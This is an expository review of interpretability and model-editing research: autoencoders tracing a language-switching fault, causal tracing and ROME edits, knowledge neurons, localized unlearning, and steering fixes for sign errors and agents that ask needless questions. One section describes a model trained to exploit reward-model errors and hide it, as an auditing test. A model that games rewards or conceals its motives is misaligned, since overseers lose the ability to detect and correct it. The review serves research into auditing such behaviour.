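Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) gives an example of the problem. A distressed user wrote in English, at 3 a.m., about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Vodka is the obvious suspect. But by the word "next", several words before "vodka", the description of the activation already mentioned Russian. A few words later it suggested broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder latent for Russia also became active at "next". (The card calls the tool that produced the descriptions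 an activation oracle, but it appears to be the same one.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also searched for names of languages in the descriptions from five conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the name of the eventual language appeared persistently, long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

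The model seemed to infer a user's native language from cues too slight to justify it, and the timing suggested that training had rewarded this guess. The researchers suspected that the supervised fine-tuning data contained faulty pairs, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. To predict such a reply, a model has to guess the original language from traces left in the translation. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

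Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the tool helped researchers discover the data "that caused this". Finding the predicted pairs strongly supports that hypothesis but doesn't quite establish it, because Anthropic reports no experiment in which it removed the pairs and retrained a model. It also doesn't report how many pairs there were or whether it corrected them. The system card attributes the behavior to "earlier versions" of Opus 4.6, which implies that it became less of a problem, but gives no rate for those versions or for the released model.

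A simpler search might also have found the faulty pairs. When a model answers English prompts in Russian, a developer can use language-detection software to search the training data for English prompts with Russian replies. This would also pick up legitimate translation requests, but those are easy to recognize. Anthropic doesn't report trying this, so we can't tell from this case how much the autoencoder added.

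### Invented details

The descriptions often include false statements about the text the model has just read. For a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

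An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why better reconstruction might not make descriptions more accurate. A stand-in for the reconstructor used each description to pick the matching activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time when the researchers made one claim in the description false. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees, compared with almost 24 degrees for a description of some other activation. Training therefore penalizes the verbalizer very little for getting such a detail wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal, which limited the growth of invented details in three families of open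 models.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) add in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In the language case, the activations might have represented a belief that the user was Russian, a plan to answer in Russian, or just some feature of translated prose. It would be hard to tell which from the descriptions alone.

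Such errors matter less here than they would elsewhere, because the researchers relied on one theme that recurred throughout each conversation and then checked their hypothesis against the training data. A wrong description would have led to a fruitless search. Acting on a description of a model's motives is riskier, because there may be no record to check it against.

### An auditing test with a known answer

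Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a model with a hidden motive that researchers had planted. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

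An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these quirks. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The agents with an autoencoder still usually failed, but this test has a baseline for comparison, which the language-switching case lacks.

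The set-up favored the autoencoder in some ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located the model's representation of reward-model errors. The output of autoencoders at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the cause, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

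The results from agents with access to training data are more relevant to a company investigating its own model. The autoencoder still helped agents that could search all the training data. It added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because they found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". These agents also did better than the ones with all the data, which tended to look in the post-training data first. An ordinary text search may therefore be enough for a developer who has the data and suspects the right training stage.

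Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. The tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training the tool for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### Why a repair needs a control

OpenAI documents a repair, while Anthropic documents only a cause. Anthropic's evidence for its cause is arguably better, though, because its researchers predicted what the faulty data would look like before they found it. Neither company used a control group, so even if both had reported that the behavior later disappeared, it would be hard to tell why.

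In another case from Anthropic's system card, an early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally referred to instructions from "Jones Foods", a fictional company from a published experiment on AI deception. Anthropic made no change aimed at this behavior, yet the final model seemed to do it much less often. Language switching could have faded in the same way, whether or not anyone corrected the faulty pairs.

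Small models would be enough for a suitable control. Anthropic could remove the faulty pairs from one model's fine-tuning data and an equal number of random pairs from another's, then compare how often each model switches language. OpenAI could train small models with and without the Nerdy reward, filtering creature words from the data for half of each group, to learn which of its two changes matters.

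We also can't tell from these cases how often such investigations succeed, because companies choose which ones to publish and are less likely to publish a search that found no cause. Both behaviors were also unusually easy to trace, since software can count mentions of goblins and detect Russian text. Flattery is much harder to trace. Wu and colleagues point out that counting phrases isn't enough to measure it, because someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

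## Correcting facts by editing the layers where they seem to be stored

The goblins remained in GPT-5.5 because its training had already begun when OpenAI found the cause. A developer who wants to correct one wrong fact would rather change a few weights in the finished model than retrain it. Researchers have taken this idea furthest with simple facts, such as which city a building is in. They estimate which layer holds the fact and rewrite it there. The rewriting often works, but the best-known method for choosing the layer is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

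### Tracing one fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Tracing takes three kinds of run:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
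3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$, to its saved value. Let the rest of the model compute as usual and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect of that activation (its "indirect effect") is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

where $o$ is the right answer and $P_*$ is a probability under noise. On a similar prompt, noise reduced one model's probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a single activation brought it back to 0.401, that activation would have an effect of 0.4.

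Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward blocks had effects of up to 6.6 points, and attention blocks had effects of up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt.

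### Writing a new fact into a layer

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first produces the neurons' activations, a vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns them into the block's output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key, such as "Space Needle", and $v$ is the value it retrieves, which includes the building's location. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the value for one key.

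To get the key $k_*$, ROME places 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. To get the new value $v_*$, it searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". It then updates the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

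Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change has rank one because it is a single column vector times a single row vector. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. Including $C$ minimizes the total squared change to the other values.

$C$ reduces how much the edit disturbs common keys. Suppose, for example, that a layer holds ten keys equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$, so $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the new key is $(1,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.1. The output for the common key shifts by $0.1/1.1$, or 9%, of the correction $v_* - Wk_*$, and the output for the rare key shifts by 91%. Without $C$, both would shift by 50%.

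Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by averaging tracing effects over many facts. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 6. Their later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once and spreads each update over several layers.

To test ROME, they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model prefers the false answer to the true one. The last column shows how often it still prefers the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not change.

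| Editing method | False answer preferred, original wording (%) | False answer preferred, rephrased (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limits on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME writes a fact more precisely than fine-tuning does. But the fine-tuned versions also changed only one layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether tracing found the right one. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and found that edits generalized best in the middle of the network, roughly where the average tracing effect was large. This result is about facts on average, so tracing could still point to the wrong layer for a particular fact.

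### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from layer 6. The researchers edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They restored five neighboring layers at a time and scaled the effect so that 1 means full recovery of the original probability. They defined edit success as

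$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

which is the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.98.

If editing a fact works better at the layers where it has a larger tracing effect, the edit score should rise with that effect. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

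Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a regression explains.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing effect explains another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. A developer would therefore do as well editing every fact at the same good layer as tracing each fact to decide where to edit it.

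The 0.947 needs some care in interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from edits failing at the last layer, which left little other variation for tracing to predict. However, the result also held for rephrased prompts and similar subjects, for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead.

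Their experiments with other editing tasks are also less open to this objection. Knowing where a fact is could be more useful for erasing it than for replacing it, so they tried four variants:

- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give whatever answer it gave under noise.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of the right answer.
- *Fact amplification* raises it further.
- *Fact forcing* makes the model give the right answer even when noise hides the subject.

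They tested these and the original task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success. Although this left much of the variation unexplained, tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where they added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 elsewhere. This is probably because fact forcing starts from the same noisy input as causal tracing, but it has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

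### Why layer 6 works anyway

An edit can override a fact without removing it. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" from layer 6 can outweigh the signal for "Seattle" from other layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. An editor needs to know where new information will take effect, but tracing finds where the model carries the information now. Conversely, Wang and Veitch argue from their work on attention heads that a successful edit is little evidence that the behavior was located where the edit was made.

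This explanation isn't settled. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, citing evidence that layers can be reordered with little effect. But Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers badly damaged a model, so they find it surprising that one layer can so easily substitute for another.

The study covers two older models, short English prompts and methods that locate facts by layer. It doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where information is, or that localization methods can never guide an edit. Tracing also highlighted the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens.

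More recent results suggest that the relationship between tracing effects and editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the correlation between the two across layers was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had declined. Gradient-based attribution and ablation agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a better measurement of the same kind wouldn't have helped predict where edits work in Dream.

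Tracing can also point to different layers when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. These are only a few examples, but two developers who traced different phrasings could easily pick different layers. Tracing is still used to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes applying MEMIT to the seven neighboring layers with the largest total tracing effect. That may do no harm, since edits often work across a wide range of layers.

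### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have tried to trace facts to individual neurons rather than whole layers. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to score the feed-forward neurons of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They kept the neurons that scored highly on many phrasings of the same fact, about four neurons per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

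These are relative changes, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.57 leaves the model's answer the same. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the answer as intended in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also found that the method locates grammar just as well as facts. In BERT, one neuron had high scores for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of test sentences. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but isn't itself plural. They conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

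Redundancy is another obstacle. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where suppressing either one does little but suppressing both sharply lowers the probability of the fact. McGrath and colleagues measured the same kind of compensation between whole layers.

### Locating the lookup instead of the answer

The best evidence that localization can help comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), who argue that causal tracing favors the wrong stage of recall. When a model processes an athlete's name, some feed-forward layers look up the sport and add it to the name's vector. Later components extract the sport and format it as an answer. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. Changing that stage leaves the original fact inside the model, where a differently worded question may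 still retrieve it.

To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they patched the paths from feed-forward blocks to the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to change which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. As controls, they fine-tuned the whole model, parts chosen by tracing, and random parts with the same number of weights.

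The edits used prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer on multiple-choice questions, which the edits hadn't used, more often than models edited anywhere else, by a margin of more than 40%. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

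The benefit was much smaller in another task, which changed every player of one sport to golf. All the localizations did about equally well there, apart from a slight advantage for the lookup layers on multiple-choice questions. Only one task supports the relearning result, because in the golf task the answer for half the players revealed the answer for the rest, and on CounterFact the models relearned almost nothing whichever parts had been edited. Still, the 16-and-64-athlete test has the controls that most editing studies lack, and it shows that the choice of localization method can greatly affect how robust an edit is.

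### Unlearning when the location is known

Guo and colleagues' edits are closely related to unlearning, which makes a trained model forget specific content, such as a person's phone number, without retraining it from scratch. Localized unlearning changes only the weights that seem to hold the content, in the hope of sparing everything else.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of choosing those weights with a random choice of the same size. The models had to forget 10% of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. On a score that combines forgetting with retention, random weights scored 0.529 in a Llama model, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods. In an OLMo model, random weights scored 0.582, compared with 0.508 to 0.542.

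Those methods may simply have picked the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues tested unlearning on knowledge whose location they controlled. They trained a model on everything it should retain, and then trained it on the material to be forgotten while updating only a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors (the parts of $W$ that each neuron adds to the output). They then ran four unlearning methods on either those vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location made no detectable difference in any of 16 comparisons (all p-values were above 0.3).

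In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known weights but reached a more favorable conclusion. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to its own 5% of the eligible weights. They scored how well each method's changes distinguished the weights holding the details from other weights, with 0.5 being chance. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it had suppressed most of the addresses. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights.

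To see whether the details were gone, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal data and asked for each forgotten email address up to 200 times. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the advantage for email addresses may not come entirely from the location. Training an equal number of random weights with the same objective would settle whether it does.

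The studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured what the models forgot and retained, but not how easily the forgotten material came back. Changing weights elsewhere in the model could hide a fact without removing it, and the edit would seem to work until someone fine-tuned the model again. Guo and colleagues found the clearest benefits under rewording and relearning. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) also report strong results from an improved way of choosing which parameters to change, so the failure of three methods in one comparison doesn't rule out a better one.

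Collateral damage depends on where the unwanted knowledge is and how much it overlaps with the rest. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model forget biology. With two of the three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the least-separated one for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the difference was small and uncertain. A developer has to arrange this separation during training, so the finding is little help with a finished model in which the subjects already overlap.

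### Implied facts and repeated edits

Most tests of an edit use reworded questions about the edited fact. A useful correction should also change outputs that depend on that fact. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the refund window as 60 days, and a developer edits this to 30. The edit is of little use if the assistant then states the new limit but still approves a refund on day 45.

Niu and colleagues describe a test by Yao and colleagues of whether an edit also changes the model's answers about facts that follow from it. For example, after an edit changes the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods passed about 50% of such tests, compared with about 90% when the question only paraphrased the edited fact.

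Their tests checked whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with a reference to Canada. After another edit, it sent people with a toothache to a lawyer but people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. ROME made the requested change in 96% to 100% of cases across two models but did much worse on both new tests. Meng and colleagues had themselves warned that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

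Storing edits in a separate memory doesn't solve the problem either. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) reports that these editors reproduce the new facts well but do about as badly as the unedited model on paraphrased questions.

Evidence on long series of edits is less complete. When Guo and colleagues changed 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16, the edits were slightly more robust on multiple-choice questions than when all 64 were changed at once. A developer who maintains a model for years would make far more edits. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) describes merging queries so that ROME and MEMIT can perform well on long sequences of unlearning requests. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites earlier papers on model collapse under repeated ROME edits and on gradual, then catastrophic, forgetting as edits accumulate. These risks are a reason for developers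 to retest old edits and unrelated abilities after each new batch.

### Inserting a false fact and correcting a real error

CounterFact tests whether an editing method can replace true answers with false ones, which is the reverse of what most developers want. Meng and colleagues chose false facts because a model gives them low probability before the edit, so a method can't succeed just by strengthening an answer that was already somewhat likely.

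Tests that insert false facts may underestimate how well a true correction carries over to implied facts. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has probably also been trained on a lot of text consistent with Canberra being the capital. The correction would agree with that text, whereas a false capital would contradict it.

Locating a real error is harder, though. Causal tracing measures how much an activation restores the right answer, which makes sense only if the model gives that answer in the clean run. *PRISM Edit* (2026) therefore traces only facts the model already gets right. A developer trying to fix a wrong answer could trace that answer instead, but if the model was guessing, there may be no stored fact to find.

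One of Meng and colleagues' tests, which used 10,000 true statements, is closer to real correction. Unedited GPT-2 XL got 22.2% of them right. ROME raised this to 99.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2% after ROME and fell to 23.2% after fine-tuning, although Meng and colleagues consider that measure too insensitive to detect much damage.

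## Correcting wrong decisions in mathematics, agents and medical triage

An edit that corrects a fact should take effect whenever the fact comes up. Many other errors are decisions that would be right in a different case, so a fix should change them only where they are wrong. A model that writes a minus sign in place of a plus must still write minus signs where they belong, and an assistant that asks needless questions should still ask when a request is unclear. Three studies from 2026 located such decisions inside language models and tried to correct them there.

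A simple way to score such a fix is its net gain,

$$G = C - D$$

where $C$ is the number of wrong decisions it corrects and $D$ is the number of right decisions it breaks. Net gain depends on the mix of cases. A fix that corrects 30% of wrong decisions and breaks 10% of right ones gains 20 on a test with 100 of each, but loses 60 if there are 900 right decisions for every 100 wrong ones. Researchers often test on roughly equal numbers, so a gain in a study can turn into a loss in use.

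### One wrong sign in a long calculation

In Agarwal and colleagues' main example, the model Qwen 2.5 72B calculated every product in a determinant correctly but put a minus instead of the required plus before the third of four terms, so it answered 323 instead of 83. The study covers sign errors by five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. The researchers used 1,000 right and wrong solutions to choose layers and settings, recorded their predictions, and then tested those predictions on 2,253 new solutions.

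For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the sign in question. They converted the activation at every layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and measured the written sign's lead over the other sign. A lead of $m$ logits means odds of $e^m$ to 1 in favor of the written sign.

In every model, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers, for 72% to 97% of the errors on determinants and 70% to 100% of those on integration by parts. But correct signs mostly peaked there too, so the researchers had found where models write signs, which may not be where the mistake begins. Their method can only detect information that is already in the form of an output token, so it could miss a mistake that begins much earlier in another form. Guo and colleagues raised a similar concern about causal tracing of facts.

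To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a single direction at two or so late layers:

$$d = W_U(\text{minus}) - W_U(\text{plus}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $W_U$ holds the weights that turn the final activation into token scores, $h$ is the output of a feed-forward block, and $\hat d$ is $d$ rescaled to length 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes whatever the block adds along $\hat d$. Setting $\alpha = 3$ replaces it with twice as much in the opposite direction. The direction comes directly from the output weights, so attribution contributed only the choice of layers.

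At $\alpha = 3$, the subtraction flipped 13 of 14 held-out minus errors by Llama 3.3 70B on integration by parts. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, it flipped 5 of 122 on determinants and 3 of 68 on integration by parts. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 errors across all five models, so the effect is specific to this direction.

### A lever that also breaks right answers

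The same subtraction also changed correct minus signs. The table combines the discovery and held-out cases, except for Llama's determinant errors and Qwen's correct minus signs on integration by parts, which include only held-out cases.

| Model | Determinants: wrong minus signs flipped | Determinants: right minus signs broken | Integration: wrong minus signs flipped | Integration: right minus signs broken |
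|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 |

In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, the subtraction broke more correct minus signs than it fixed wrong ones. Counting the broken signs makes the Llama result of 13 out of 14 look much less impressive. In the correct solutions of that held-out set, the subtraction preserved all 46 plus signs but broke the only minus sign, for a net gain of 13 − 1 = 12. In the discovery set, it broke all 23 correct minus signs, so across both sets it fixed 21 signs and broke 24, a net loss of 3.

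Subtracting the direction reliably changes the sign in most models, so the direction causally affects the sign. Subtracting it isn't yet a repair, because the direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is correct. A repair would also need a way to recognize a wrong minus sign, and the study found no direction that does this. The researchers already knew which signs were wrong when they intervened. A developer who didn't know this could lower the score of the minus token everywhere, which needs no localization and would presumably do similar damage. Agarwal and colleagues don't report this baseline.

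The one encouraging exception is Qwen on integration by parts, where the intervention flipped 13 wrong signs and broke none of the 50 right ones. All these results cover only the sign. At high strength the models often didn't reach a readable answer, so the researchers couldn't score enough complete solutions to tell how often a corrected sign led to a correct answer.

### Why Phi-4 hardly moved

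Phi-4's sign errors were the most consistently late of any model's, at 97% and 100% on the two tasks, but they were also the hardest to flip. One reason is that many layers write the same sign. Llama has some of this redundancy too. On its integration errors, the wrong sign led by 14.6 logits on average. Removing the direction from the most important layer reduced that lead by 3.5 logits, and removing it from five located layers reduced it by 7.1. Removing it from random sets of five layers reduced the lead by an average of 0.3.

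In Phi-4, about 15 layers push toward the written sign. On determinants, the two layers chosen for steering supply only 19% of the feed-forward blocks' total push. Ablating the 15 highest-scoring layers together reduced the lead by just 1.3 logits, which suggests that other parts of the model compensated for most of the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found for factual recall.

The other reason is that Phi-4's wrong answers had large leads over the correct ones. For a typical determinant error, the wrong sign led by 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to 1. Steering at $\alpha = 3$ left roughly 58% of that lead, or 10.3 logits. That is still odds of about 30,000 to 1, so the model writes the same sign. Only two of Phi-4's discovery errors flipped at this strength, and they had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits. At $\alpha = 12$, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors,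 so the direction does have a causal effect in Phi-4, but flipping these errors takes very strong steering.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that the type of layer matters. Some layers push toward minus regardless of what the model is about to write, while others strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. They argue that the second type is harder to correct by subtraction. This doesn't fit Llama, which has layers of the second type but had the highest flip rate in the study. The size of the lead and the number of layers involved explain the results better.

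Twenty-three of the study's 29 scored predictions were correct, including the one that Phi-4 would resist. That one presumably came from interventions on the discovery cases, because nothing in the localization suggested it. Jing and colleagues likewise found that a weak trial predicts an intervention's effects much better than static localization does.

### An agent that asks needless questions

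In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied a decision that is easier to correct, whether an AI agent acts on a request or asks a question first. They first tried to fix a different fault. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models asked a sensible question, received the answer, and then asked again. Before looking inside the models, the researchers changed the scaffold, the software that assembles the agent's prompts, to show the agent its earlier question. The fault disappeared in both models they tested. Editing the weights would have been a poor substitute because it might have taught the agent never to ask twice, even when it should.

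The study then examined unnecessary questions. The agent sees three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once when only one item fits and once when several do. Only five of 13 model families met the study's requirement that a model sometimes ask and sometimes act when the request is clear. Four of them asked needless questions about 84% to 90% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 36% of the time.

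For each family, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask. The probe was almost perfect, but on Qwen so was a classifier that used only the content of the prompt (AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99), so this alone says little about where the decision happens. They then changed the activation $a$ along the probe's direction $d$ (scaled to length 1), just before the reply begins:

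$$a' = a + (t - a\cdot d)\,d$$

This sets the activation's value along $d$ to a target $t$ and changes nothing else. The milder target is the average value in episodes where the model acts. The stronger target is in the same direction but twice as far from the average in episodes where the model asks a question. For example, if the value averages 2 before a question and −1 before an action, the two targets are −1 and −4.

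| Model | Needless questions flipped, stronger target | Needless questions flipped, milder target | Flipped by random directions, milder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

These episodes were held out, and the researchers chose the layer and strength using only training episodes. The flips also persisted when the models wrote full replies. Qwen acted on the correct item in 95% of its replies.

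The random control is weaker than it looks. At other layers, random directions flipped at most one of 74 episodes, but the researchers tested them only with the milder target. That result should therefore be compared with the flip rates of 12% to 20% in four families, not with those of 72% to 100%. The two kinds of episode also have nearly the same average along a random direction, so moving to the "acting" average barely changes the activation. A control that changed the activation by as much as the real intervention, but in a random direction, would be more informative.

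A second control used a "style" direction, which the researchers computed without labeled failures from the difference in activations between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. With the milder target, this direction flipped 5 of 74 questions on Qwen, compared with 15 for the probe's direction, and all 76 on Gemma, compared with 9. A developer could therefore have found a more effective direction for Gemma without tracing the failure.

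The study also found that in four families the models correctly represented the request as clear even when they asked a needless question about it. Changing this representation removed at most one question in the two families where the researchers tried it. Training these models to recognize clear requests would therefore target something that already works. In Phi-4, the needless questions came with real signs of uncertainty, so such training might help there.

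### Steering only when two probes disagree

Pushing every decision toward action would also suppress useful questions, just as subtracting "minus" breaks minus signs that were correct. Zavattari and colleagues avoided this with gated steering, which steers the model only when the first probe indicates that it is about to ask a question and a second probe indicates that the request is clear.

The test on Qwen used 200 new scenarios in each of three runs. Total failures fell from 91 to 24, 86 to 17 and 95 to 16. The model asked only two to four fewer useful questions per run, out of about 93. In those cases it acted on an ambiguous request instead of asking, which may be worse than asking an unnecessary question. For instance, shipping the wrong draft does more harm than taking a moment of the user's time.

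Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions led a simulated overseer, which watched only some of the episodes, to intervene more often. Interventions rose from 67 to 80 in the first run, from 65 to 66 in the second, and from 72 to 82 in the third. With gated steering, there were 9, 0 and 2. This is good evidence against that particular instruction, though a prompt with worked examples might have done better.

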